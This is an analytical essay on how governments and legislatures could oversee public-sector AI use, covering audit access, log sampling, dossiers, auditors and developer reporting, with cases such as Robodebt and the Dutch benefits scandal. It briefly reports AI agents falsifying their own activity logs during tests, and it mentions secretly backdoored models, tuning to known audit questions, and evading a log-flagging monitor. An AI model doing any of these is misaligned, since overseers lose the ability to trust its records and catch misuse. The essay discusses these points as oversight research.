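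For administrative decisions, such as granting a permit or a benefit, Canada has a directive on automated decision-making, which took effect in 2019. Before a department lets software make or support such a decision, it must answer a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This covers matters such as the data the system uses, how much the decision affects people and whether they could recover from a mistake. The score puts the system in one of four levels:

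- At level I, where effects are small and easy to reverse, the department needs no peer review.
- At level II, an outside expert reviews the system, although that expert can be a government employee from elsewhere.
- At level III, a person must make the final decision.
- At level IV, where effects may be severe and permanent, a person must also decide, and the department needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

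The department must publish its assessment and at least a summary of the peer review. Such a directive would have required South Wales Police to ask how their face recognition software treated different groups before a court told them to ask. A reviewer can also catch mistakes while they are easy to fix.

But the department fills in the questionnaire itself and usually picks the reviewer, and the government enforces the directive against its own departments. The process produces plenty of material for an outside overseer to read, but it does not provide outside oversight. The directive also might not cover the list of names, because passing a suspect to an investigator is probably not the kind of administrative decision it refers to.

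### The European Union's right to documents

The European Union's AI Act would probably cover the police version of the list, but not the same system used by a spy agency. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a contractor. If a spy agency lent its system to the police for ordinary crime, the exemption would not cover that use. Member states wanted the exemption because EU treaties leave national security to them. As a result, oversight of some of the most powerful uses of AI depends entirely on national arrangements like those in the Netherlands.

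Within its scope, the Act lets fundamental rights authorities obtain the documentation it requires for the high-risk uses it lists, including many in policing, migration and public benefits, when they need it for their work. These authorities are public bodies, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, that already enforce EU laws against discrimination and other abuses. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the authority that supervises AI products to organise a technical test.

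This could have helped in the Bridges case, where the software's maker kept its training data secret, because an authority could have asked for the technical file and then for a test. But to stop the police from using the software, an equality body needs more than the file. It needs powers under its own national law or help from another authority.

The right to see documents is also of little use until the documents exist. The duties to write technical files, keep logs and assess effects on fundamental rights are part of the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Companies and agencies had fairly complained that the technical standards were not ready. But an authority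 that investigates a police system before the rules apply may find that no one has been required to write the technical file it wants to see.

### Committees that must wait until an operation is over

Parliaments could in principle fill the gap that the AI Act leaves around national security. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they can by comparing whether parliamentary oversight bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia could lawfully learn of an autonomous cyber operation as it happened. The paper uses this term for an attack in which software acts without a person approving each step.

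Five of the six have some legal route to classified material and can meet in secret. India's defence committee has no legal right to classified operational briefings. But the laws that give committees this access generally keep them away from particular operations that are still running:

- Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all, whether past, present or planned.
- France's may not see current operations or the instructions the government gave for them.
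- Britain's can normally examine an operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is over.
- Germany's oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can withhold some matters.

Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees, could receive such a report under current law. Even that depends on who runs the operation. The intelligence committees are told about covert action, but if the military carries out the same attack, the law requires only a quarterly briefing to the defence committees. By contrast, the Pentagon must report within 48 hours a sensitive operation to kill or capture a particular person.

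The paper suggests that governments agreed to share secrets with the committees because these limits kept the committees from second-guessing operations in progress. The limits are understandable, since a leak could get people killed and a committee is badly placed to run a war. But they also mean that a committee may not learn about an autonomous operation until its effects have spread far beyond the target.

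The paper covers only parliamentary committees, so it does not establish that live operations are hidden from everyone outside the executive. It leaves out Britain's judicial commissioners, who approve surveillance before it starts, and the Dutch CTIVD, which can look into the intelligence services' systems while they work. It also slightly overstates the restrictions in British law. The British committee may consider a live operation if the prime minister asks it to or an agency volunteers the information, though both exceptions depend on the government's willingness to disclose it.

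Malik and colleagues scored the committees themselves. As a check, they had three separate instances of a language model score the same laws. The model's scores matched theirs in only 53% of cases, but under those scores, too, at most one committee would qualify. This somewhat supports the main result, though having lawyers from each country score the laws would be a better test.

### Notice within 72 hours

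The paper proposes that the government notify a designated committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive cyber system that can act without human approval and might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the target and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had established who was responsible and weighed whether the attack was proportionate. It would not include the classified evidence. The committee could question the people who carried out the internal review in closed session, and would eventually publish a redacted summary.

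A minister could postpone the committee's review during an operation, but would have to give reasons and lift the delay when the operation ended. This proposal is based on a similar rule that already applies to Canada's parliamentary security committee. The executive would keep its secrecy during the operation, but a dated record would exist outside its control. If officials later claimed that nobody had foreseen damage to a hospital, the committee could check what they had written at the time.

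The right to question staff is probably the strongest part. Officials can easily write that they did a proportionality assessment, but it is harder for several of them to give consistent accounts of one that never took place. Malik and colleagues admit that this reasoning is untested and that legislators often avoid detailed inspection because it takes so much work. They expect a specific notice with a deadline to make the work more manageable. It might, but a committee whose majority supports the government could still file the notice and do nothing.

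They also acknowledge that the duty could be easy to avoid. In their basic version, it begins once the government has decided internally that a commander is responsible for the system, so a government could avoid it by never making that decision. They therefore want the law to tie the duty to the authorisation itself. A government might also have a person approve every step without checking it, and then claim that the system was not autonomous. A better law would cover systems that choose the target or effectively determine the choice, even if a person gives the final approval.

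The proposal requires the government to notify the committee after authorising an operation, but not to get its approval first. A cyberattack can be over in minutes, so the committee might learn of the damage too late to prevent it. The proposal is worth adopting because it would preserve evidence with fairly little burden, but it would restrain a reckless government only if that government feared the later review. It also covers only offensive cyber operations, so neither the list of names nor the search for protesters would trigger a notice.

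### Robodebt: warnings without a stop

Notices and reviews help only if someone acts on what they reveal. Welfare payment scandals in Australia and the Netherlands show that people can fail to act even when nothing is secret and several bodies have legal powers. Neither scandal involved a modern language model. The Australian system used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch system combined harsh rules with an older kind of risk-scoring model.

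From 2015 the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to find welfare recipients it thought it had overpaid. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and honestly reported no income while claiming benefits from January. Averaging would give them A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so they would seem to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The government asked people to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and treated the apparent overpayment as a debt if they could not.

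Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages in this way did not fit the law. The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 that the proposal sent to the cabinet left this out. Three outside institutions then had a chance to stop the scheme in 2017:

- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can demand documents and question officials, investigated complaints and recommended improvements to fairness and communication. The report did not settle whether the scheme was legal. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, and the government went on to cite the report in its own defence.
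- Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in March that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which would have led to a public decision with wider influence. It accepted the result for the one person and carried on with everybody else.
- A Senate committee recommended in June that the government put the scheme on hold. The government did not.

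The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government stopped using averaging and conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt against Deanna Amato. In an earlier case, it had recalculated another woman's debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism" and calculated that it cost over half a billion dollars more than it saved.

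The Ombudsman had the authority to investigate further but relied too much on what the departments chose to explain. The tribunal understood the legal problem and its decisions were binding, but each applied to a single debt. No body was both willing and able to turn a correct decision in one case into an order covering hundreds of thousands of cases. This gap matters for AI because software repeats the same mistake in every case, while people appeal individually.

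### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters when they claimed help with childcare costs. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the costs or could not document paying it, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back, leaving families owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a model that scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and staff examined those with the highest scores.

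As in Australia, someone inside the agency saw the problem early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. That August the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families in the same investigation. He recommended compensation but could not order it, and the parents waited years.

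The courts could have ordered a change, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the judges had contributed to an "unprecedented injustice". It also blamed ministers for giving parliament late and incomplete answers, and parliament itself for passing laws that left little room for individual hardship. Politicians had demanded a hard line on benefit fraud after an earlier scandal. Some of the bodies that should have held the tax authority to account therefore shared its assumptions.

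The Dutch data protection authority had the strongest powers over the data, since it could inspect systems and impose fines. In July 2020 it found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held dual-nationality records for 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. By then the tax authority had stopped using the model and the cabinet had resigned over the scandal. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

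The model was only part of the cause, and many families would have suffered under the all-or-nothing rule without it. But it affected whom officials checked. A parent who received a demand could not tell that nationality had played any part, and an appeal court looking at that parent's receipts would not have found out either. The Ombudsman could see that the 232 families had been treated unfairly without understanding the software, but the discrimination came to light only after members of parliament and journalists had asked questions for years and a regulator had examined the data.

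Both systems were also easier to reconstruct than most modern AI. Carney could use a calculator and a copy of the law to show that Robodebt was wrong, and the Dutch regulator could find nationality in a list of the model's inputs. A language model that reads a claimant's whole file may be influenced by a foreign surname even if no field is marked "nationality", and it can write a plausible explanation that never mentions the name.

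## What access and expertise would a capable overseer need?

An investigator who suspects that a foreign surname influenced a benefit decision can test this by giving the model the claimant's file under a Dutch surname and then under a Turkish one, and comparing the results. She needs to repeat the test many times because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The test is fair only if she uses the version of the model that handled the original claim, with the same standing instructions and databases. If the agency has since replaced the model and kept no copy of the old instructions, she can only test a different system.

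An overseer needs at least seven kinds of evidence to judge both what the agency did and how the model behaves. The table shows how they apply to the police agency's list of names.

| Evidence | What it could show about the list | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Who asked for what and when, what the model answered, and which tools it used | Officials may do part of the work in another program |
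| System instructions | Whether someone told the model to favour or ignore certain people | Officials can get the same result by choosing the data |
| Model version | Which model produced the names, so that others can test it | The agency may not have kept that version |
| Connected data | Which records the model could search and which ones officials left out | It doesn't explain why they left them out |
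| Test results | How often the model confuses people with similar names, and whether the agency knew | The tests may not resemble real police work |
| User permissions | Who could run searches, change the instructions or delete a name | Colleagues may share an account |
| Legal basis for each use | Which law or warrant the agency relied on | An official may have written it afterwards |

Most of this evidence is useful only in combination. The logs might show that an analyst uploaded mortgage applications from 12 districts, and the data records might show that the agency held applications from 60. The permissions would narrow down who could have chosen those 12. To find out why they were chosen, the overseer also needs a right to interview staff and read their emails.

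The agency has to create much of this evidence before anyone suspects a problem, because nobody can produce a log of a conversation that the system never recorded. But full logs contain a second copy of whatever people typed, including medical notes and intelligence, so the agency should restrict who can read them and record who does.

### A hospital system without usage logs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, gives staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General set out to learn how clinicians were using them, but its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that the VA had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work.

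The inspectors relied instead on 135 prompts that staff had chosen to share through an app built by two employees. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. The prompts show what some people used the tools for, but they are probably not typical, because people tend to share prompts that worked well. A nurse who pasted in a patient's chart and got a dangerous answer would be unlikely to share that prompt with colleagues.

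The inspectors also searched for mentions of AI in the VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. They found none, but the form had no category for AI, and the VA could not tell which medical records staff had written with a chatbot. Someone investigating a wrong dose might therefore never learn that a chatbot had drafted the note. The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations rated serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At that error rate, the absence of reports is probably due more to gaps in the reporting system than to the safety of the tools.

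The VA does document many of its other systems. Its 2025 inventory lists 367 uses of AI and classifies 215 as high-impact, according to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services* (2026). For high-impact systems already in use, the inventory records whether the VA completed steps such as testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and staff training, though some entries are much more detailed than others.

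However, the VA had not classed the two chat tools as high-impact, so those requirements did not apply. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines. The VA Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that can end up in a patient's record. Most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared were for much the same tasks as Ambient AI Scribe, a note-writing tool that the VA did class as high-impact. Recognizing this similarity took more knowledge of hospital work than of machine learning, and the official in charge of the healthcare inspections is a doctor.

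The inspectors still prompted changes without logs. The VA's patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for an AI category in the error reports, but the request had not led to a formal decision. After the inspectors published a warning in January 2026, the centre planned to have the category added in an upcoming update to the reporting system. The department later accepted all three of the inspectors' recommendations, one only "in principle". A private researcher who noticed the same gap could have written about it, but the VA would have had no duty to reply.

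### What testing a model can show

If the VA's inspectors had wanted to examine the model behind a chat tool, they could have asked for several kinds of access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish them by what an auditor can see:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send prompts to the system and read the answers.
- With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a prompt), and can train it further. Grey-box access gives only some of this.
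- With what the paper calls outside-the-box access, the auditor can read about the system's development and use, including its documentation, code, training data, internal test results and details of its deployment.

The surname test needs only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least this much access, because black-box tests produce concrete evidence about the particular system and work however it is built. It also warns that overly broad access could expose a company's trade secrets or help attackers. Black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice only if the auditor tests it as the agency runs it, so the paper goes too far in claiming that they are guaranteed to do so. A test on the developer's public website could miss an instruction that the police had added to their own copy.

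Casper and colleagues accept that testing a model with prompts is useful but think it misses too much. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and may miss a failure that appears only in rare circumstances. A developer that knows the test questions could also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently, and can train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

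The Pentagon fears that a supplier might secretly train a model to fail in some rare case. Inspecting the weights would give the Pentagon a better chance of finding such a flaw than its tests on imitation tasks, though it might still miss one. Inspectors could also learn from documentation what the developer trained the model on and which problems it already knew about, but they would have to check these claims because a developer can leave things out.

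None of these methods would show what an agency had done with the model. Answering a prompt does not ordinarily change a model's weights, so if a Pentagon analyst used Claude Gov to search for protesters, an auditor could later examine every weight and read every document Anthropic had written about the model without finding a trace of the search. Some AI products remember past conversations, but they do so by storing text outside the model, which amounts to keeping a log. Evidence about use has to come from whoever runs the system, and for Claude Gov that was the Pentagon and its contractors.

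### How many records would someone have to read?

If an overseer obtained the Pentagon's logs, it would have to choose which records to read, because nobody could read them all. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to a headline that Nextgov ran beside Graham's *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (2026). Just one prompt from each user would produce more than a million logged uses.

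One method is to read a random sample. If a share p of all uses is improper, then each randomly chosen record has a chance of 1 − p of being proper, and the chance that all n records in the sample are proper is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of including at least one improper use, that figure must be no higher than 5%. The sample therefore needs about this many records:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

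If one use in 1,000 is improper, an overseer needs to review 2,995 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one improper use. If one in 10,000 is improper, the overseer needs to review 29,956. At ten minutes a record, the smaller sample would take about 500 hours and the larger one about 5,000, nearly three years' work for one person. Either sample would contain only about three improper uses on average.

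A sample with no improper uses also doesn't rule out serious abuse. If an auditor reads 2,995 records and finds nothing wrong, the true share of improper uses is probably below 0.1%. But a million uses could still include nearly 1,000 improper ones, far more than a government would need to harass its opponents.

The overseer could instead have software read every record and flag the suspicious ones for a person to check. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 uses are improper, and that the software flags 90% of the improper uses and 1% of the proper ones. It would flag 10,089 uses, of which 90 would be improper and 9,999 proper, so fewer than one in 100 flagged uses would be improper. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

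By checking the software's flags, reviewers would find up to 90 improper uses in a third of the time the random sample took to find three. But they would also dismiss about 111 false alarms for every real case, and people who do that all day may start to dismiss real cases too. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the number of flags to about 1,090, which would take around 180 hours to check.

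The Pentagon's real volume could be much larger. If each GenAI.mil user sent one prompt a day, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 17,000 false alarms daily, enough to occupy about 350 people full time. An overseer would do better to concentrate on the riskiest uses. Suppose all 100 improper uses came from one office with 10,000 uses. At that 1% rate, a random sample of 299 of the office's records would have the same 95% chance of including at least one improper use. To decide where to look, the overseer could use the user permissions and the list of connected databases to identify which offices can search records about Americans.

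Both calculations assume that the logs are complete. If the analyst ran the search for protesters on a system that kept no logs, the overseer could read every available record and still not find it.

The sample of 2,995 is also large enough only if reviewers recognise misuse whenever they see it. If they notice only half of the improper uses, the sample has to grow to 5,990. The software's 90% catch rate is made up, and officials who learned what the software flags could word their prompts to avoid being flagged. In the mortgage example, reviewers could have read and approved every prompt. To catch the abuse, they would have needed to compare the districts the police searched with those the police ignored, and to know enough about mortgage fraud to judge whether it explained the difference.

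Overseers have already begun to use AI. The VA Office of Inspector General used Copilot Chat, one of the two tools it was investigating, to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses, and its staff checked the output against the original material. Nothing suggests that using a tool under investigation distorted the findings, and checking the sources was the right precaution. But a model that reviews logs can also miss cases of misuse, and checking what it flagged won't reveal what it missed. An overseer could measure this by planting invented cases among the logs and counting how many the model finds.

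### Looking for AI in public documents

Outsiders can learn a little even when an agency shares nothing. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. They used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote.

In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, the estimated share of AI writing was close to zero for every source. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. On average, Pangram flagged about 5% of the text in the American documents and 7% in the Chinese ones, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which government uses AI more. The highest American figure, 10%, came from *Military Review*, an Army journal. Press releases from the White House science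 office showed no sign of AI writing, but the 2026 sample had only five.

Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that detectors can make mistakes and that a writer can fool them by rephrasing the text. There is also little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. The company helped pay for the study, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat it with another detector. A detector can show only that somebody probably used AI to write a published document. Officers who write journal articles with a chatbot may work in units that never use AI to choose targets.

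Journalists and academics can use the method without anyone's permission, which is its great advantage. The researchers suggest treating a rising score as a reason to look more closely, for example by searching purchase records or interviewing officials. The method could also show that an agency uses AI for writing without having disclosed it. But it could not detect the police agency's list or the search for protesters, because neither would appear in a public document.

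### A file for every system

An overseer's work would be much easier if agencies had to assemble most of the evidence in advance. Caputo proposes that they keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on when they make rules or decide individual cases. It would have nine parts:

- what the system does, and how much influence it has over the decision
- where its training data and working data come from
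- how well it performs, including for different groups of people
- how testers tried to make it fail, and what they found
- how the agency will monitor it
- what anyone can reconstruct about the reasons for a particular output
- how the system has changed over time
- which officials are responsible for it
- what the supplier's contract allows, including rights to audit the system and limits based on trade secrets

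The dossier would be part of the official record that courts examine when someone challenges an agency's decision. A claimant could argue, for instance, that the agency had never tested the system on people with her kind of disability. If the Dutch tax authority had needed a dossier for its risk model, it would have had to list nationality among the data the model used. Leaving nationality out would have been evidence against the authority.

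Caputo also wants agencies to update the dossier and give notice when a new version of a model materially changes the results, the reasoning or the effect on particular groups. Suppose an agency replaces its model and the share of disability claims rejected rises from 20% to 30% under the same law. The agency has in effect changed the rule. Without a record of the change, claimants would see only their own rejections, and an auditor might test the new model without realising that an older one had made the disputed decisions.

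The dossier would cover only some of the items in the evidence table. It describes a system, so it would not record an analyst's search for protesters on a particular day. It probably would not apply to the list of names either, because giving investigators a lead is neither making a rule nor deciding a case. Congress could extend the requirement to policing and intelligence, with a classified version where necessary.

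Logs would also help with a problem Caputo discusses: officials who are supposed to check a model's recommendations often just accept them. He suggests tracking how often each official overrules the model and how quickly they approve its advice. Logs could show, as a dossier could not, that an official who approved 400 recommendations in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each.

Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency provided good documentation and independent checks. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. The presumption would give agencies a good reason to test their systems and would spare judges from evaluating the software themselves. But if the auditors did poor work, the courts would be deferring to a mistake,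 and the claimant would have to find it without the auditors' access.

Caputo therefore proposes three layers of auditors. Each agency would have its own audit unit. GAO and the inspectors general would check from outside, and a central office, perhaps in the White House budget office, would review the systems with the largest effects. The agency units could catch many errors early, but they and the central office would work within the executive branch's chain of command. The plan's independence therefore depends mostly on GAO and the inspectors general, and Caputo says both would need more technical staff.

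The Supreme Court has made it harder for Congress to create an independent auditor within the executive branch. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, it overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. This strengthens the case for putting new technical staff in GAO or in Congress itself, since both are outside the executive branch.

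### Private auditors

Governments could also hire the expertise. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that private firms and non-profits should examine the developers of the most advanced models. These auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security using information the public can't see, such as training records, a model's internals and interviews with staff.

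The authors note that companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. Criminals could get around a developer's safeguards if it published exactly how they work. Someone else must therefore examine those details on the public's behalf, and companies should not be "grading their own homework". The authors doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or can move fast enough. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and to firms that test their computer security. A firm that audited several developers could also compare their practices, and agencies that bought the same model could rely on one thorough audit instead of each running its own.

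Brundage and colleagues acknowledge well-known problems with private auditing. The company under examination often pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient and lets the company shop around for an easy one. Audits can also become box-ticking exercises. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

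One proposed scale grades audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the proposal. An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes the system, so an official who relies on last year's certificate may be misinformed about the current system.

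Even a better audit of this kind would not amount to oversight of the government, because the proposal covers companies that develop advanced models and leaves out organisations that only use them. Brundage and colleagues say society needs separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings.

A private firm could examine an agency's use of AI, but if the agency hired it, the firm would have the same reason to be lenient as a firm paid by a developer. It would be better for GAO or an inspector general to hire the firm, obtain the records using their own legal powers and decide what to publish. The firm's staff would need security clearances for classified work, and the office hiring the firm would have to check that it was not also working for the agency or its AI supplier.

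### Technical staff for Congress

O'Keefe proposes giving Congress its own permanent group of specialists, a Congressional AI Research Office, to assess whole AI systems, including how developers built them and what safeguards surround them. He doesn't want Congress to depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, because the center belongs to the executive branch. If the president were eager to deploy a system, the center's staff would be judging a project that their own superiors supported.

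The office would have separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. This arrangement would have helped the three Democratic senators who complained in September 2026 about agencies' rapid adoption of AI. They would still have lacked the votes to issue a subpoena, but they would have had engineers to tell them what to ask and whether the Pentagon's answers made sense.

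Each party's experts might find what their party wanted. Legislators could then dismiss an inconvenient test by citing their own staff, and ordinary members would struggle to tell who was right. The shared staff could reduce this risk by running the tests and giving both sides the results. The partisan teams would then argue about what the results meant, which would be legitimate because whether a system's error rate is acceptable is partly a political question.

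O'Keefe expects the office to rely heavily on evaluations by outside groups and the executive branch, so its staff would need to be good at finding weaknesses in other people's work. For example, they might notice that the police had tested their system only on cases that ended in a conviction. Members of Congress could also try prototypes in the office's secure facilities, which might teach them more than a written briefing.

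O'Keefe designed the office mainly to help Congress decide whether to approve risky systems before agencies deploy them. A proposal to Congress would describe the model, its safeguards, its test results, and its permitted users and purposes. That covers much of the evidence table, but the logs would not exist yet. O'Keefe also wants Congress to keep watching an approved system, and suggests that other AI systems could automate some of the reporting. The office's staff could check those reports independently only if Congress required agencies to keep logs and gave the staff a right to read them.

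## What can a developer properly contribute to public oversight?

Congressional staff with a right to read an agency's logs would still need someone to explain the entries, and the people who know best often work for the developer. An engineer can tell an overseer what a risk score measures, or whether an odd answer came from a fault in the model. She needs no authority over the agency to do this, as long as someone else decides what to do in response.

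| Task | What the developer supplies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Building records | Software that logs each use in a form outsiders can read | Legislators set what the agency must keep; the oversight body chooses what to read |
| Documenting failures | Known faults and what triggers them | The agency decides whether to use the model anyway; the oversight body judges that decision |
| Testing for the intended use | Test methods and error rates | The agency defines the task; legislators and courts set the limits on acceptable errors |
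| Training inspectors | Lessons and practice systems | The oversight body chooses what its inspectors examine |
| Answering questions | Documents and engineers' testimony | The oversight body decides which answers to believe |
| Reporting suspected misuse | The facts that caused the suspicion | The oversight body decides whether to investigate, and what it has found |

### Records, faults and tests

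A developer can design its system to produce records that overseers can use, even if the developer can't read them. Anthropic could not see the risk scores that Claude Gov gave to prompts, but if the Pentagon stored those scores, its inspector general could use them to choose which prompts to read first. The developer would only have to document what the scores mean and say when a new version changes them, so no company would need to see state secrets.

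AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software, need a log that they can't alter. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI, OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during tests in July 2026. The paper recommends that a separate system record what an agent does.

AI companies already offer the Pentagon much of the help in the table. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In agreements signed in July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI promised briefings on how their models perform, simulated exercises, and forecasts of the risks future models might bring. The Pentagon receives this help as a customer, but the companies could give GAO,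 the inspector general and the congressional committees many of the same briefings with little extra work.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She considers it a conflict of interest for them to report on their own products. That is a good reason not to rely on their reports alone, but an overseer can usually give more weight to a company's admission of a specific fault than to its assurance that a product works well, because the admission may cost it sales. This doesn't apply to warnings about how powerful the next model will be, which can also serve as advertising. If Fujitsu had given the courts a full list of Horizon's known bugs, Seema Misra's lawyers could have used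 it in her defence. An overseer should treat such a list as a starting point and have someone independent look for what the company left out.

Tests also need to match the work the system will do. After the Pentagon signed the four agreements, its AI office did not fully answer DefenseScoop's questions about whether and how it had vetted the models for operational use. Suppose the developer of the police agency's system tests it on old mortgage applications and finds that it attaches the wrong person's record to one file in 200. In a batch of 40,000 applications, that would be about 200 errors. The developer can report that figure and explain that most errors involve common surnames, but it has no special standing to say whether the police may open investigations at that error rate.

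Developers could also train inspectors, for example by planting a misuse in a practice system and asking them to find it in the logs. Inspectors who learn only from the developer may look only where the developer expects trouble, so they should also hear from its competitors and critics. In a real investigation, the developer's engineers should answer the oversight body directly, not through the agency. The contract could let auditors see trade secrets in confidence, which would avoid the problem that South Wales Police had with the maker of its face recognition software.

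### Police patrols and fire alarms

The last task, reporting suspected misuse, is the most contentious. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to watch the executive. In "police-patrol" oversight, it inspects agencies routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it relies on others to complain, then investigates.

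McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms were more efficient for Congress than patrols, because other people do the watching and officials who expect complaints may behave better. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), Congress has tended to favour alarms, partly because they make headlines while routine monitoring wins few votes.

Fire alarms work poorly for secret uses of AI. Bawn points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the people who raise them are by definition affected by what the agency decides. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it and can call his representative, but someone whose records an intelligence agency has searched usually doesn't know. Another problem is that people complain when an agency denies them a benefit but not when it grants them one, even wrongly, as Cameron and Gordon (2021) note in *Fire Alarms and Democratic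 Accountability*. They also describe research by Canice Prendergast on how this affects officials' behaviour. The political allies whom the police left off the list would be very unlikely to object. A developer's engineer may therefore be one of the few people outside the agency who could raise an alarm.

Cameron and Gordon call whoever raises the alarm a "sentinel" and warn that sentinels have interests of their own. A developer that depends on an agency's business has a reason to keep quiet, and one that has just lost a contract has a reason to exaggerate. A sentinel with extreme views may also raise so many alarms that the overseer stops listening.

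They add that people often dismiss an alarm they can't check. Much of their chapter is about voters, but this problem is especially bad with classified work. If a developer announced that the Pentagon had misused its model, it could not publish the prompts, and the Pentagon could deny the claim. An inspector general could read the prompts in private and find out who was right. Without such a body, the public would have only a supplier's word against its customer's.

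Someone still has to actively check how the government uses AI, because a developer may not know about misuse and its silence therefore proves little. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

### What six senators asked the companies

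On 25 March 2026, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators asked AI companies what they would do if they discovered misuse. Their letters, published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), asked each company:

- when it would tell the appropriate congressional committees that the Pentagon was using its products unlawfully or unethically
- whether its contract limited its freedom to do so, with documents to prove it
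- how engineers with security clearances could alert company leaders without them to possible misuse
- what it did, through contracts or technical controls, to make its products auditable.

The letters went to OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft AI and Amazon Web Services, according to a press release from Sen. Warner's office. The senators asked for answers by 3 April. None of the six companies appears to have published a reply, though some may have answered privately. The senators were in the minority and could not normally compel a reply.

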